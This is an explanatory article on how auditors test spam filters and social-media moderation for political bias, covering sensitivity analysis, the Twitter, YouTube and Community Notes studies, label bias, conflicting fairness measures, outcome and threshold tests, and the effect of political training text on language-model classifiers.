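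They prove that under this condition no classifier can identify the group correctly more than 1 − η of the time. An auditor can therefore test overlap by training a classifier to predict the party from the text. If it is right 99% of the time, η cannot exceed 0.01. Some emails then have almost no counterparts in the other party's mail, and a method that reweights emails to balance the parties may give one message the weight of a hundred.

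A small number of phrases can together nearly identify the party behind a political text, even when no single phrase reveals much. Suppose parties A and B send equal amounts of mail, and A uses each of ten phrases twice as often as B, independently of the others. An email with all ten phrases is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to come from A, a probability of 99.9%. D'Amour and colleagues show more generally that strict overlap limits the total information the features can carry about the group, so as features are added, each must reveal less on average.

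Auditors often drop emails that have no match, as Iqbal and colleagues did. That may exclude the most partisan emails, which would contain the most cues for a filter that had learned to recognise a party.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) suggests instead discarding the parts of the text that only reveal the treatment, which here is the sender's party. For each email, a language model would predict the chance of it being marked as spam if A sent it and if B sent it. The auditor would then compare emails from the two parties that have similar pairs of predictions. A candidate's name in the signature would be ignored if it made no difference to either prediction.

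This helps only if the remaining text overlaps, and methods differ on what counts as content. Suppose a filter has learned to penalise a slogan that only party A uses. In Gui and Veitch's approach, wording that comes only from the treatment (here, the party) is part of the direct effect, so the penalty counts as a response to the party. The earlier method of Veitch and colleagues holds the relevant text fixed, including the slogan, so the penalty counts as a response to content. Gui and Veitch's reading seems better for a political audit, but a provider could reply that it would penalise any slogan that users reported as often as this one.

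### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

Since auditors rarely measure everything, they can ask how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn their result. This is *sensitivity analysis*. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the basic formula for a regression as the hidden variable's "impact times its imbalance":

bias = impact on the outcome × imbalance between the groups

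Their own example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of support for peace. A critic might object that people in village centres were both more likely to be injured and more peaceable to begin with. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the peace score by about 0.40 to explain the whole result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether an effect that large is believable.

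The same arithmetic applies to Gmail. Suppose that after matching, the filter flags 60% of A's emails and 20% of B's, a 40-point gap similar in size to the smaller matched gaps in the 2020 study. A hidden "bad reputation" could explain all of it if the filter flagged 80% of mail from senders with bad reputations and none from the others, and if 75% of A's mail but only 25% of B's came from such senders:

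impact × imbalance = 80 points × (0.75 − 0.25) = 40 points

No variable can raise the chance of being marked as spam by more than 100 percentage points, so the imbalance between the parties must be at least 40 points to explain the whole gap. A variable with a weaker effect would require a larger imbalance, so a slight difference in reputation could not explain the whole gap.

Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single figure, the *robustness value*. It is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden variable would have to explain in both the group and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero:

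RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = R² / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the group explains after accounting for the controls. With equal numbers of emails from each party and the flag rates above, R² is 0.167, f² is 0.2 and the robustness value is about 0.36. A hidden variable that explained less than 36% of the variation in both party and spam placement could not account for the gap. The imagined reputation variable explains 25% of the variation in party and 60% of the variation in spam placement that party leaves unexplained, which is just enough to account for the gap.

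For matched pairs, auditors can use a method that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed. It looks at pairs in which only one email went to spam. If the emails in a pair differ in nothing relevant except party, and party has no effect, each is equally likely to be the one in spam. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the most that a hidden difference could tilt the odds of which email in a pair came from A. The chance that A's email is the one in spam can then be at most:

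Γ / (1 + Γ)

If results within pairs are independent in the example, only A's email goes to spam in 480 of 1,000 pairs, and only B's does in 80. Because this ratio is six to one, a hidden difference would need a Γ of about 6 to make the pattern unsurprising, even if it predicted spam placement almost perfectly.

Nobody outside the mail providers has the data to check whether reputation was that lopsided in 2020. The required impact is believable, because The Markup found that Gmail's spam rates for two candidates for the same nomination differed by almost 79 points. An imbalance of 50 percentage points between the parties is a stronger claim, which the later evidence about bought lists makes possible but doesn't establish. Collecting more emails from the same campaigns would not help, because a larger sample does not protect an estimate from a missing variable, as Cinelli and Hazlett point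 out.

Cinelli and Hazlett show that it can be misleading to assume informally that a hidden variable is no stronger than the measured ones. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) similarly reports that older methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the controls are correlated with the hidden variable. Such a correlation is likely in email, since a campaign that writes desperate appeals may well buy mailing lists too.

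Jung and colleagues chose a plausible strength more carefully. In simulated police data where they knew the true disparity, they deleted 20 recorded reasons for the stops and checked how strong a hidden factor they had to allow for before their range of estimates included the true disparity. A factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon was more than enough. When they allowed for a factor of that strength in the real data, the disparities against Black and Hispanic people remained. A mail provider could run the same test by hiding its complaint records from its analysts and measuring how much their estimate changed.

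## Do the two sides break content rules at different rates?

Mail providers keep their complaint records private, so auditors of spam filters mostly have to guess how much the senders' conduct differs. Social media posts are usually public, so an auditor can measure what each side's users posted without relying on the platform, then work out how often a politically neutral rule would have punished them.

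Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang, Tauhid Zaman, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known study of this kind, *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, in *Nature* in October 2024. They examined Twitter (now X), which many conservatives accused of censoring them.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), a statement from Rand's university. They then randomly sampled 9,000 of these users, half of whom had used #Trump2020 at least once and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded the news links each account shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. It had suspended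 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

To measure conduct, the researchers rated the websites that the accounts linked to. They took 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news), and asked eight professional fact-checkers how trustworthy each one was. Conservatives often say that fact-checkers lean left, so the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. This panel of 970 was balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The panel gave relatively high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as to The New York Times and The Washington Post, and the lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's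 News and Real News Right Now.

The median Trump account shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden account, according to the balanced panel's ratings. The Trump accounts still shared far more when the researchers used only the ratings from the panel's Republican members.

The Republican-only ratings are the strongest part of the design. If liberal raters had created the difference by marking down conservative sites, it should have shrunk or disappeared when only Republicans rated the sites. Republicans on a survey panel may not think like those who posted #Trump2020, who might trust sites that other Republicans have barely heard of. That disagreement would be hard to describe as liberal bias because both groups are Republican.

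### What a neutral rule would produce

Mosleh and colleagues also examined what would happen if a platform punished users for sharing low-quality content, regardless of their politics. According to the caption of their chart, reproduced in Iyer's *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (2024), neutral policies "will lead to political asymmetries in suspension rates".

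An invented rule shows why. Suppose each low-quality link carries the same chance p of getting its account suspended, whoever posts it. After n links:

P(suspended) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an account that posts 5 such links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, and one that posts 20 has an 18.2% chance. The rule uses no information about politics, but a group whose members post four times as many links will lose nearly four times as many accounts.

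These figures resemble Twitter's, but that doesn't confirm that Twitter was neutral, because the ratio depends on the rule. If p is 10%, the chances are 41% and 88%, a ratio of only about 2 to 1. A rule that suspends everyone who posts more than 15 links would suspend only the second account. All three rules are neutral and start from the same fourfold difference in conduct. An auditor therefore can't subtract a ratio of 4 in links from a ratio of 4.4 in suspensions and call the remainder bias.

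Rand told MIT Sloan that the higher suspension rate among conservatives is "not evidence of bias on the part of tech companies". That is roughly right if he means the suspension rates alone. A gap is evidence of bias only if it is more likely under biased enforcement than under neutral enforcement. When the two sides' conduct differs this much, both kinds of enforcement would probably produce a large gap in the same direction.

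### Why the study does not clear Twitter

The same reasoning prevents anyone from using the gap as evidence of neutrality. Suppose 25% of Trump accounts and 5% of Biden accounts are heavy sharers of low-quality news. Two very different platforms could then produce the suspension rates that the researchers found:

| | Neutral platform: Trump accounts | Neutral platform: Biden accounts | Biased platform: Trump accounts | Biased platform: Biden accounts |
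|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sharers suspended | 76% | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| Other accounts suspended | 0.75% | 0.75% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| All accounts suspended | 19.6% | 4.5% | 19.6% | 4.5% |

On the biased platform, a Trump supporter who shares little low-quality news is nearly four times as likely to lose their account as a similar Biden supporter. Comparing accounts that share similar links would distinguish the two platforms, but only if the links captured everything the platform had good reason to punish.

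The two sides probably did not break Twitter's rules at the same rate. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* summarises an earlier study of the 2020 election, which found that suspended users used more curse words and derogatory language and tended to share more right-leaning news. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts affiliated with the QAnon conspiracy theory. David Broniatowski, an engineering professor, describes the removal in Jackson (2025), *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, a collection of replies from researchers. The accounts disproportionately shared right-wing content, and Twitter removed them during the nine months that Mosleh and colleagues studied. Some of the suspended Trump supporters may therefore have lost their accounts because of their ties to QAnon, regardless of what news they had shared.

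A ban on promoting QAnon applies to everyone, but Twitter could easily have predicted whom it would affect. As with Duke Power's diploma requirement, the question is then whether the rule served a legitimate purpose, which we can't determine by counting links.

Twitter also enforced its rules inconsistently. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* reports that Donald Trump's supporters copied a tweet in which he accused his opponents of trying to steal the election, and Twitter put warning labels on only some of the copies. The text was identical, and most of the copies appeared within the same ten minutes. Party can't explain why Twitter treated the copies differently, because Trump's supporters posted all of them. But a platform this inconsistent could also have treated the parties differently without outsiders noticing.

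MIT Sloan's statement on the study by Mosleh and colleagues acknowledges that their analyses "do not rule out the possibility of any bias". Reason points out that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly why the company suspended these users.

### Comments that disappeared from YouTube

Researchers need a record of what a platform removed to test its decisions more directly. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) built one for YouTube by collecting comments on the same videos in January and June 2018. They counted a comment as moderated if it had disappeared in between. About 3.2% of the 84,068 comments in their sample, which covered 258 videos, disappeared.

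The study classified each video as left- or right-leaning based on how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared its publisher's website on Twitter. 4.20% of comments disappeared under right-leaning videos, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones.

The comment sections also differed in other ways. Comments under right-leaning videos contained more swear words, a category that included racial slurs, and the videos themselves drew more dislikes and were more often false according to fact-checkers. The researchers used propensity scores, as Iqbal and colleagues did for email, to match comments on:

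- the video's views, likes and dislikes
- whether the comment used words from each of eight categories, such as swearing, laughter and accusations of lying
- whether the publisher was politically extreme
- whether fact-checkers had found the video false, and whether the comment came before or after their verdict

After matching, the comment removal rates were 2.52% under right-leaning videos and 2.51% under left-leaning ones. The uncertainty range for the difference was −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points, so if the model is right, any remaining penalty was small. Comments were still 51% more likely to be removed under videos from extreme publishers than under those from centrist ones, and 65% less likely under true videos than under false ones.

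Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, present the same data as two formal tests, independence and separation. Independence is another name for an outcome gap of zero, and the YouTube data fail that test. Separation requires equal removal rates among comments that have the same values of J, the factors that can justify removal:

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

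The researchers found no evidence against separation.

The reliability of the separation test depends on the choice of J. Slurs clearly belong in it, but the eight word categories also covered public officials ("mayor"), American places ("texas"), foreign countries and personal pronouns, and using these words breaks no rule. The researchers included these categories because they were associated with removal, and all four were more common under right-leaning videos. If YouTube had been wrongly removing ordinary political talk, controlling for such words could have hidden it. This is the included-variable bias that Jung and colleagues found in police data. Somewhat reassuringly, Jiang and colleagues got nearly the same result with a different dictionary, whose categories were swearing, money, work, biology and punctuation.

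The result also depends on the fact-checkers' ratings. Jiang and colleagues tested what would happen if the fact-checkers were strongly biased against conservatives by reclassifying every right-leaning video rated "half true" or "mostly true" as true. Under that assumption, moderation was biased against right-leaning videos. When they reclassified only the "mostly true" videos, the result did not change. They did not endorse the claim that fact-checkers are biased against conservatives, but a reader who believes a strong version of it has grounds to reject their conclusion.

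The results also depended on how the researchers defined left and right. When they excluded publishers close to the centre, the estimated bias switched repeatedly between the two sides as the cut-off changed. With a broader definition of "extreme", they found a statistically significant difference of 0.37 percentage points in what they call the leftward direction. They dismissed it as having little practical impact, though it is about a seventh of a removal rate of 2.5%. These checks support their claim that the data show no consistent bias against conservatives, but they give weaker support to the claim that moderation was even-handed.

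Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube's software or staff, the channel's owner, or the commenter had removed a comment. When they simulated commenters deleting up to half of the missing comments at random, the left–right result did not change. But channel owners presumably don't delete at random. A conservative channel that removes liberal replies would raise the removal rate under right-leaning videos without any action by YouTube. The study also labeled the politics of videos, not commenters, so it can't show whether YouTube treated conservative commenters differently from liberal ones.

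The study also has no data on comments removed before January 2018. If YouTube's software removed the worst comments within minutes, the study covers only those the software missed at first. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it analyses comments about a September 2024 presidential debate that were still visible when the researchers collected them. It still cites Jiang and colleagues for the view that moderation is generally unbiased once hate speech and extremeness are held fixed, which may be true, but the evidence for this is from 2018.

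### What happens when users replace the fact-checkers?

Another weakness of the Twitter study is that it rated whole websites. It therefore counted links to true stories on unreliable sites against the people who shared them, and missed false claims posted without a link. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoids this problem by studying judgements of individual posts. It also avoids relying on professional fact-checkers by using data from Community Notes, X's system for letting users correct one another.

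Any participant can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and others vote on whether the note is helpful. X attaches the note to the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This requirement, known as bridging, prevents one side from getting notes published merely by outnumbering the other. Suppose 90 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning users rate a note on a Republican's post, and 85 of the left-leaning users but only 3 of the right-leaning users find it helpful. The note would win a simple vote with 73% support, but it fails the bridging requirement.

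Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

| | Democrats' posts | Republicans' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 39.95% | 60.05% | 1.50 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 6.78% | 10.41% | 1.54 |
| Number of notes rated helpful | 5,911 | 13,658 | 2.31 |

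The ratio in the last row is the product of the other two. The first row is weak evidence about accuracy, because people propose notes on posts they merely dislike. For example, only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts reached helpful status.

The second row is more informative because it shows that a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts won approval from both sides. If Democrats had been flooding those posts with frivolous notes, that share should have been smaller. The odds that a note would succeed were 60% higher for a Republican's post, and 63% higher after adjusting for the topic and for the poster's follower count, verified status and number of posts.

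This directly answers the charge that fact-checkers are biased. If their bias were the whole reason that platforms sanction Republicans more, the difference should disappear in a system that doesn't use fact-checkers and gives conservatives an effective veto. Posting volume can't explain the difference either, because Renault and colleagues found that Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394, even after Elon Musk bought the company and the Republican share rose.

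However, that sample counts posts, not views. A post that more people see has more potential critics. If Republicans' posts reached more people in 2023 and 2024, they would have attracted more notes even if they were no less accurate. The adjustment for follower count applies to the success rate of proposed notes, not to the number proposed.

The votes reflect the quality of the note as well as the accuracy of the post. A false post goes unflagged if nobody writes a convincing correction. If the people who check Republicans' posts write better notes, that explains part of the difference in success rates.

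Bridging also excludes the falsehoods that divide people most. Rand argues in MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* that crowds should supplement professional fact-checkers, not replace them, because partisan disagreement can keep an accurate note from ever appearing. The 2.3 ratio therefore covers only posts that people on both sides could recognise as misleading, and the ratio for other misleading posts is unknown.

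In Jackson's collection, the computer scientist Przemyslaw Grabowicz suggested that Community Notes may lean right because right-wing users engage more with political posts on X. Grabowicz had not tested the idea. If it is correct, the real difference between the parties would be larger than 2.3 to 1.

### Removals that users thought were wrong

Two groups can lose content equally often for very different reasons. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American social media users whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021).

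| Group | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |

Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16% compared with 10%). The differences for conservatives are smaller than one would expect from the public argument. Conservatives reported only slightly more content removals than liberals, and the statistical tests compared conservatives with moderates, who reported the fewest removals. Only 29 participants were very conservative, so the figures for that group are rough.

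The researchers then analysed longer answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account. Among conservatives, 20% described removed content that the researchers considered clearly false, often about Covid-19, and 10% described removed hate speech. Among transgender participants, 21% described posts that a site had removed as "adult" although they seemed to follow its rules. One had posted a Tumblr selfie with tape covering the chest, which the site's rules allowed. Black participants more often described losing posts about racism or racial justice.

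Haimson and colleagues concluded that platforms mostly removed conservatives' content for breaking rules, but often removed transgender and Black users' content by mistake or in unclear cases. If so, removal rates are a poor guide to who was treated unfairly.

But the evidence is entirely self-reported. The researchers could not see the posts or confirm that a platform had removed them. The question also counts only removals that the user disputed. Suppose platforms remove content from half of the users in each of two groups, and 70% of the affected users in one group object but only 50% in the other. The survey would show removal rates of 35% and 25%, even though the platforms treated both groups the same. People who reject a platform's rules on misinformation will report more wrongful removals under those rules.

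The researchers also had to decide which removals were justified. They disclose that they are all politically liberal, and say they tried to limit the effect by considering answers independently of each participant's politics. Some of their categories still involve the judgements in dispute. For example, they coded posts that insulted or criticised men or white people separately from hate speech, and a conservative researcher might have combined the two. A politically balanced panel like the one in the Twitter study would have been a useful check, if participants could supply the original posts.

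### Other users, periods and countries

The people in the Twitter study had posted campaign hashtags, which makes them unusually political. Rand accepts that they do not represent Americans in general, so the study does not establish that the average conservative shares more misinformation than the average liberal. This limits the claim about conservatives more than the claim about enforcement, because the researchers were trying to explain the suspensions of these particular accounts.

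According to Reason, Mosleh and colleagues suggest that conservatives may have shared more falsehoods simply because they saw more of them, as conservative politicians and other prominent figures were sharing more at the time. The researchers avoid concluding that conservatives are psychologically more inclined to share falsehoods. A neutral rule would produce a gap under either explanation.

A more serious objection concerns timing, because the researchers sampled accounts just before an election whose loser claimed it was stolen. Reason's article argues, without offering data, that after their 2016 defeat Democrats surely shared more dubious explanations for it than Republicans did. Rand replies that the study's argument would work equally well if liberals shared more misinformation and platforms suspended them more often. This reply defends the study's logic but doesn't show that the difference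 in conduct is permanent.

Other data suggest that the difference is not confined to one autumn. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023. The Community Notes results also held across subjects. Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with successful notes about health, 73% of those about politics and 64% of those about the economy.

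Some evidence also comes from outside the United States. In a survey experiment in 16 countries, conservatives shared more false claims about Covid-19 than liberals did, and conservative politicians in Britain and Germany linked to lower-quality news than liberal ones did. These findings are about the two sides' conduct and don't show how platforms treated them in those countries.

The studies also don't settle which rules a platform should have. In a 2023 survey that Rand helped to conduct, 93% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said that platforms should try to reduce harmful misinformation, according to MIT Sloan. Even neutral enforcement would therefore apply a policy that Democrats want more than Republicans do. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of which actions people want platforms to take against particular articles, notes that if people disagree about many of the articles,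 no process can satisfy nearly everyone. It also cites earlier research in which liberal and conservative raters agreed more after looking into a story themselves, though some partisan differences remained.

Enforcement can also be biased even when the two sides behave differently. Broniatowski found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts, which leaned right, at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. Broniatowski attributes this to flawed enforcement rather than political bias, partly because Facebook seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content too. But Facebook may have made more mistakes against one side than the other, and comparing removal rates doesn't show whether it did.

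ScienceUpFirst's *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* summarises a study that found evidence of political bias in removals by Reddit's discussion moderators. Most of these moderators are volunteers who run individual forums, so the result does not contradict the findings about Twitter and YouTube.

Enforcement can also change faster than users do. Filippo Menczer's research group found no evidence of platform bias on Twitter in 2019, but he told Jackson that such studies cannot rule out censorship today. He mentioned reports that X had suspended several liberal journalists under Musk. Mosleh and colleagues counted suspensions from before Musk bought the company, cut its moderation teams and reinstated many of the people it had banned.

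## When do error rates mislead?

Removal rates don't show which side a platform wrongs more often, so an audit can count the platform's mistakes instead. Error rates seem to avoid the problem that the two sides post different things, because each rate covers only one kind of post, either acceptable posts or violations. Breaking the rules more often therefore doesn't automatically raise either rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 8% of one party's acceptable posts and 2% of the other's, it looks biased however the parties behave.

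This appearance can be false, as in the example of the hypothetical mail filter that applied one rule to everyone. A more basic problem is that someone has to decide which posts are acceptable.

### When the raters lean

Suppose parties A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 100 of each party's posts break the rules. Human raters label all the posts to give auditors a reference standard. The raters find every real violation, but they wrongly label 10% of A's 900 acceptable posts as violations, and none of B's. The reference standard then has 190 violations for A and 100 for B.

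| | Perfect classifier | Classifier that copies the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's posts flagged | 10% | 19% |
| Share of B's posts flagged | 10% | 10% |
| A's violations it appears to miss | 47% | 0% |
| B's violations it appears to miss | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who trusted the labels would report that the perfect classifier misses nearly half of A's violations. The copying classifier would appear flawless, although it removes 90 acceptable posts from A and none from B. This problem is called *label bias*. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not expose it, and a company that trained a classifier on their labels would reproduce the raters' bias and count it as accuracy.

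Even a few rating errors can make a classifier's error rates look unequal. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of each party's real violations and never flags an acceptable post. Party A has 100 real violations and 900 acceptable posts. If raters wrongly mark 13 of those acceptable posts as violations, the classifier appears to miss 23 of A's 113 violations, the 10 it really missed plus the 13 mislabelled posts. That is a miss rate of 20%, twice the rate for B if B's posts are labelled correctly. Because violations are rare, mislabelling a small share of acceptable posts can add substantially to the number of labelled violations.

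In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found the same fragility in criminal justice, where researchers judge prediction tools against arrest records. In two real datasets, even small biases in the arrest records could cast doubt on conclusions about racial bias. They propose a sensitivity analysis that shows how the result changes under different assumptions about the labelling errors in each group. A moderation audit could include the same analysis. In the example above, it would show that wrong labels on 1.4% of A's acceptable posts would account for the whole gap.

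Raters' politics affect their labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, found that raters further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14), the opposite of the usual complaint about liberal raters. This correlation doesn't establish label bias against a party, because raters who are equally strict with everyone's posts would inflate both parties' violation counts.

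The choice of raters can also change how accurate a classifier appears. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) examined comments on news about LGBTQ+ people and found that political leanings affected raters' disagreements more than sexual orientation did. Language models not specially trained for the task matched the labels of Democrats and independents about equally well, and those of Republicans less well. The models' answers were the same in each comparison, so their measured errors depended on whose labels counted as correct.

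### Why the measures conflict

Even with perfect labels, an auditor has to choose among measures that pull against each other. *Precision*, also called positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of flagged items that really are violations. It shows how far anyone should trust a flag, and equal precision for both parties sounds like a reasonable demand. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how it constrains the error rates:

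FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. The equation follows from the definitions, so it applies to any classifier, including a human moderator.

Suppose 40% of A's posts and 10% of B's break the rules. The classifier catches 80% of each party's violations, and 80% of its flags are correct for each party. Out of 1,000 posts from each:

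| | Violations | Caught | Flagged in total | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 320 | 400 | 80 of 600 | 13.3% |
| B | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 of 900 | 2.2% |

The classifier is six times as likely to flag an acceptable post from A as one from B. To raise B's false positive rate to A's level, it would have to wrongly flag 120 of B's posts, and only 40% of its flags on B would then be correct. Apart from trivial cases, precision and both error rates can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the classifier never flags an acceptable post.

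Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the figures. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

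An operator can equalise the error rates, but usually only by setting a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and nearly equalises the false negative rates too. In moderation, that would mean removing one party's post with a score of 0.40 while leaving up the other party's post with the same score. Someone who demands equal error rates may therefore be asking the operator to hold the parties to different standards.

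The false positive rate can also change without any change in how people are treated. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that adding low-risk people to a group lowers its rate, because they enlarge the denominator without adding mistakes. If party A published another 600 harmless posts and the classifier passed them all, its rate would fall from 13.3% to 6.7%, even though the same 80 acceptable posts would still be removed.

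Error rates are still useful. If a flag removes a post automatically, auditors have a strong reason to consider users who were wrongly flagged, but if it only sends the post to a human reviewer, missed violations may matter more.

### What outcome tests measure

Auditors who can't see everything people post may still be able to run an *outcome test*, which needs only a sample of the posts a platform removed. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test for lending. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has apparently held minority applicants to a stricter standard. The equivalent test for moderation compares precision. If 90% of A's removed posts and 60% of B's turn out to be violations, the platform seems to have removed B's posts on weaker evidence.

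A single threshold can produce those figures. Suppose a platform removes every post that is at least 50% likely to break the rules. A's posts are either 5% or 90% likely to break them, and B's are either 5% or 60% likely. The platform removes the 90% posts from A and the 60% posts from B, so its precision is 90% for A and 60% for B. The outcome test indicates bias against B, even though the platform applied the same threshold to every post.

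*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses a similar example about police searching cars. *Infra-marginality* means that the test averages over all the flagged cases, including those far above the threshold, although a double standard would show in the marginal cases, which only just crossed it. If a party's violations are blatant, flags against it will have high precision whatever the threshold.

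The Community Notes figures are open to this objection. Users could have proposed more flimsy notes on Republicans' posts, even though the higher success rate of notes on those posts seemed to rule this out. If the posts included more blatant falsehoods, notes correcting those falsehoods could have succeeded easily and raised the average.

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the *threshold test*, which tries to estimate the threshold itself. In their model, an officer judges the probability that a driver is carrying contraband and searches the car if the probability exceeds a threshold for that driver's group. Two figures are observable:

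search rate = share of the group's drivers above the threshold

hit rate = average probability among those drivers

The search rate and hit rate for each group in a police department aren't enough to determine three unknowns, which are the group's search threshold, average risk and spread of risks. Simoiu and colleagues give two examples with identical search and hit rates, but a different group faces the lower threshold in each. Their test gets the missing information by analyzing many departments together. They assume that risks follow beta distributions, a particular family of curves, and that a department's effect on those risks combines with the group's in a simple, fixed way.

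They applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. The estimated search thresholds averaged 15% for white drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% compared with 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which instead suggests bias against Black drivers.

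For a political audit, auditors would need several forums or teams of moderators in place of the police departments. They would also have to assume that no legitimate factor changes the threshold for one party more than for the other. Simoiu and colleagues concede that officers might search for cocaine on weaker evidence than for marijuana, and their data do not record which drug an officer suspected. A platform might similarly remove suspected incitement on weaker evidence than suspected spam. Label bias can also affect the results, because a "hit" in moderation is usually another rater's opinion rather than a physical fact like contraband in a car.

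Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, warn that threshold tests are sensitive to the exact form of the model. They suggest a test that combines two comparisons. In moderation, it would indicate bias against B only if the platform removes B's posts more often and a smaller share of B's removed posts turn out to be violations. They prove that its conclusion is right as long as one group's share of the cases steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the risk increases. This was roughly true in their data on loans, law students, reoffending and police searches, but they did not examine content moderation.

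Without this condition, both comparisons can be wrong. In the example with one threshold, suppose 30% of A's posts have a risk of 90% and 40% of B's have a risk of 60%. The platform then removes a larger share of B's posts, and a smaller share of those removals is correct, so both comparisons wrongly indicate bias against B. The guarantee doesn't apply because A's share of the posts falls to zero at a risk of 60% and then rises to 100% at a risk of 90%.

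A company that audits its own software doesn't have to estimate the threshold, because an engineer set it. But the scores could still contain a hidden double standard if the software rates one party's posts higher than equally bad posts from the other.

### Language models as classifiers

Platforms and researchers increasingly use language models to produce those scores, and developers train the models on large amounts of text that nobody labelled for fairness. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political text in the training data affects a model's later decisions. They further trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on left- or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. They then used the same labelled examples to teach every copy to detect hate speech and misinformation.

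The copies were almost equally accurate at detecting hate speech overall, but they did better on different targets. For hate speech against Black people, the left-leaning news copy scored 89.9 and the right-leaning Reddit copy 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the Reddit copy scored higher, 86.9 to 86.2. On misinformation, left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning outlets and missed more misinformation from outlets such as CNN, while right-leaning copies did the opposite.

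The copies differed only in their additional training text, so the experiment is good evidence that political training data can change a classifier's errors. The effects on hate speech detection were small and not entirely consistent. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning copies tended to be better at detecting hatred of men, but the right-leaning Reddit copy had the worst score of the four on that target. The experiment compared errors across targets of hate speech and across news outlets, so the results don't show how often each copy would wrongly flag a Democrat or a Republican.

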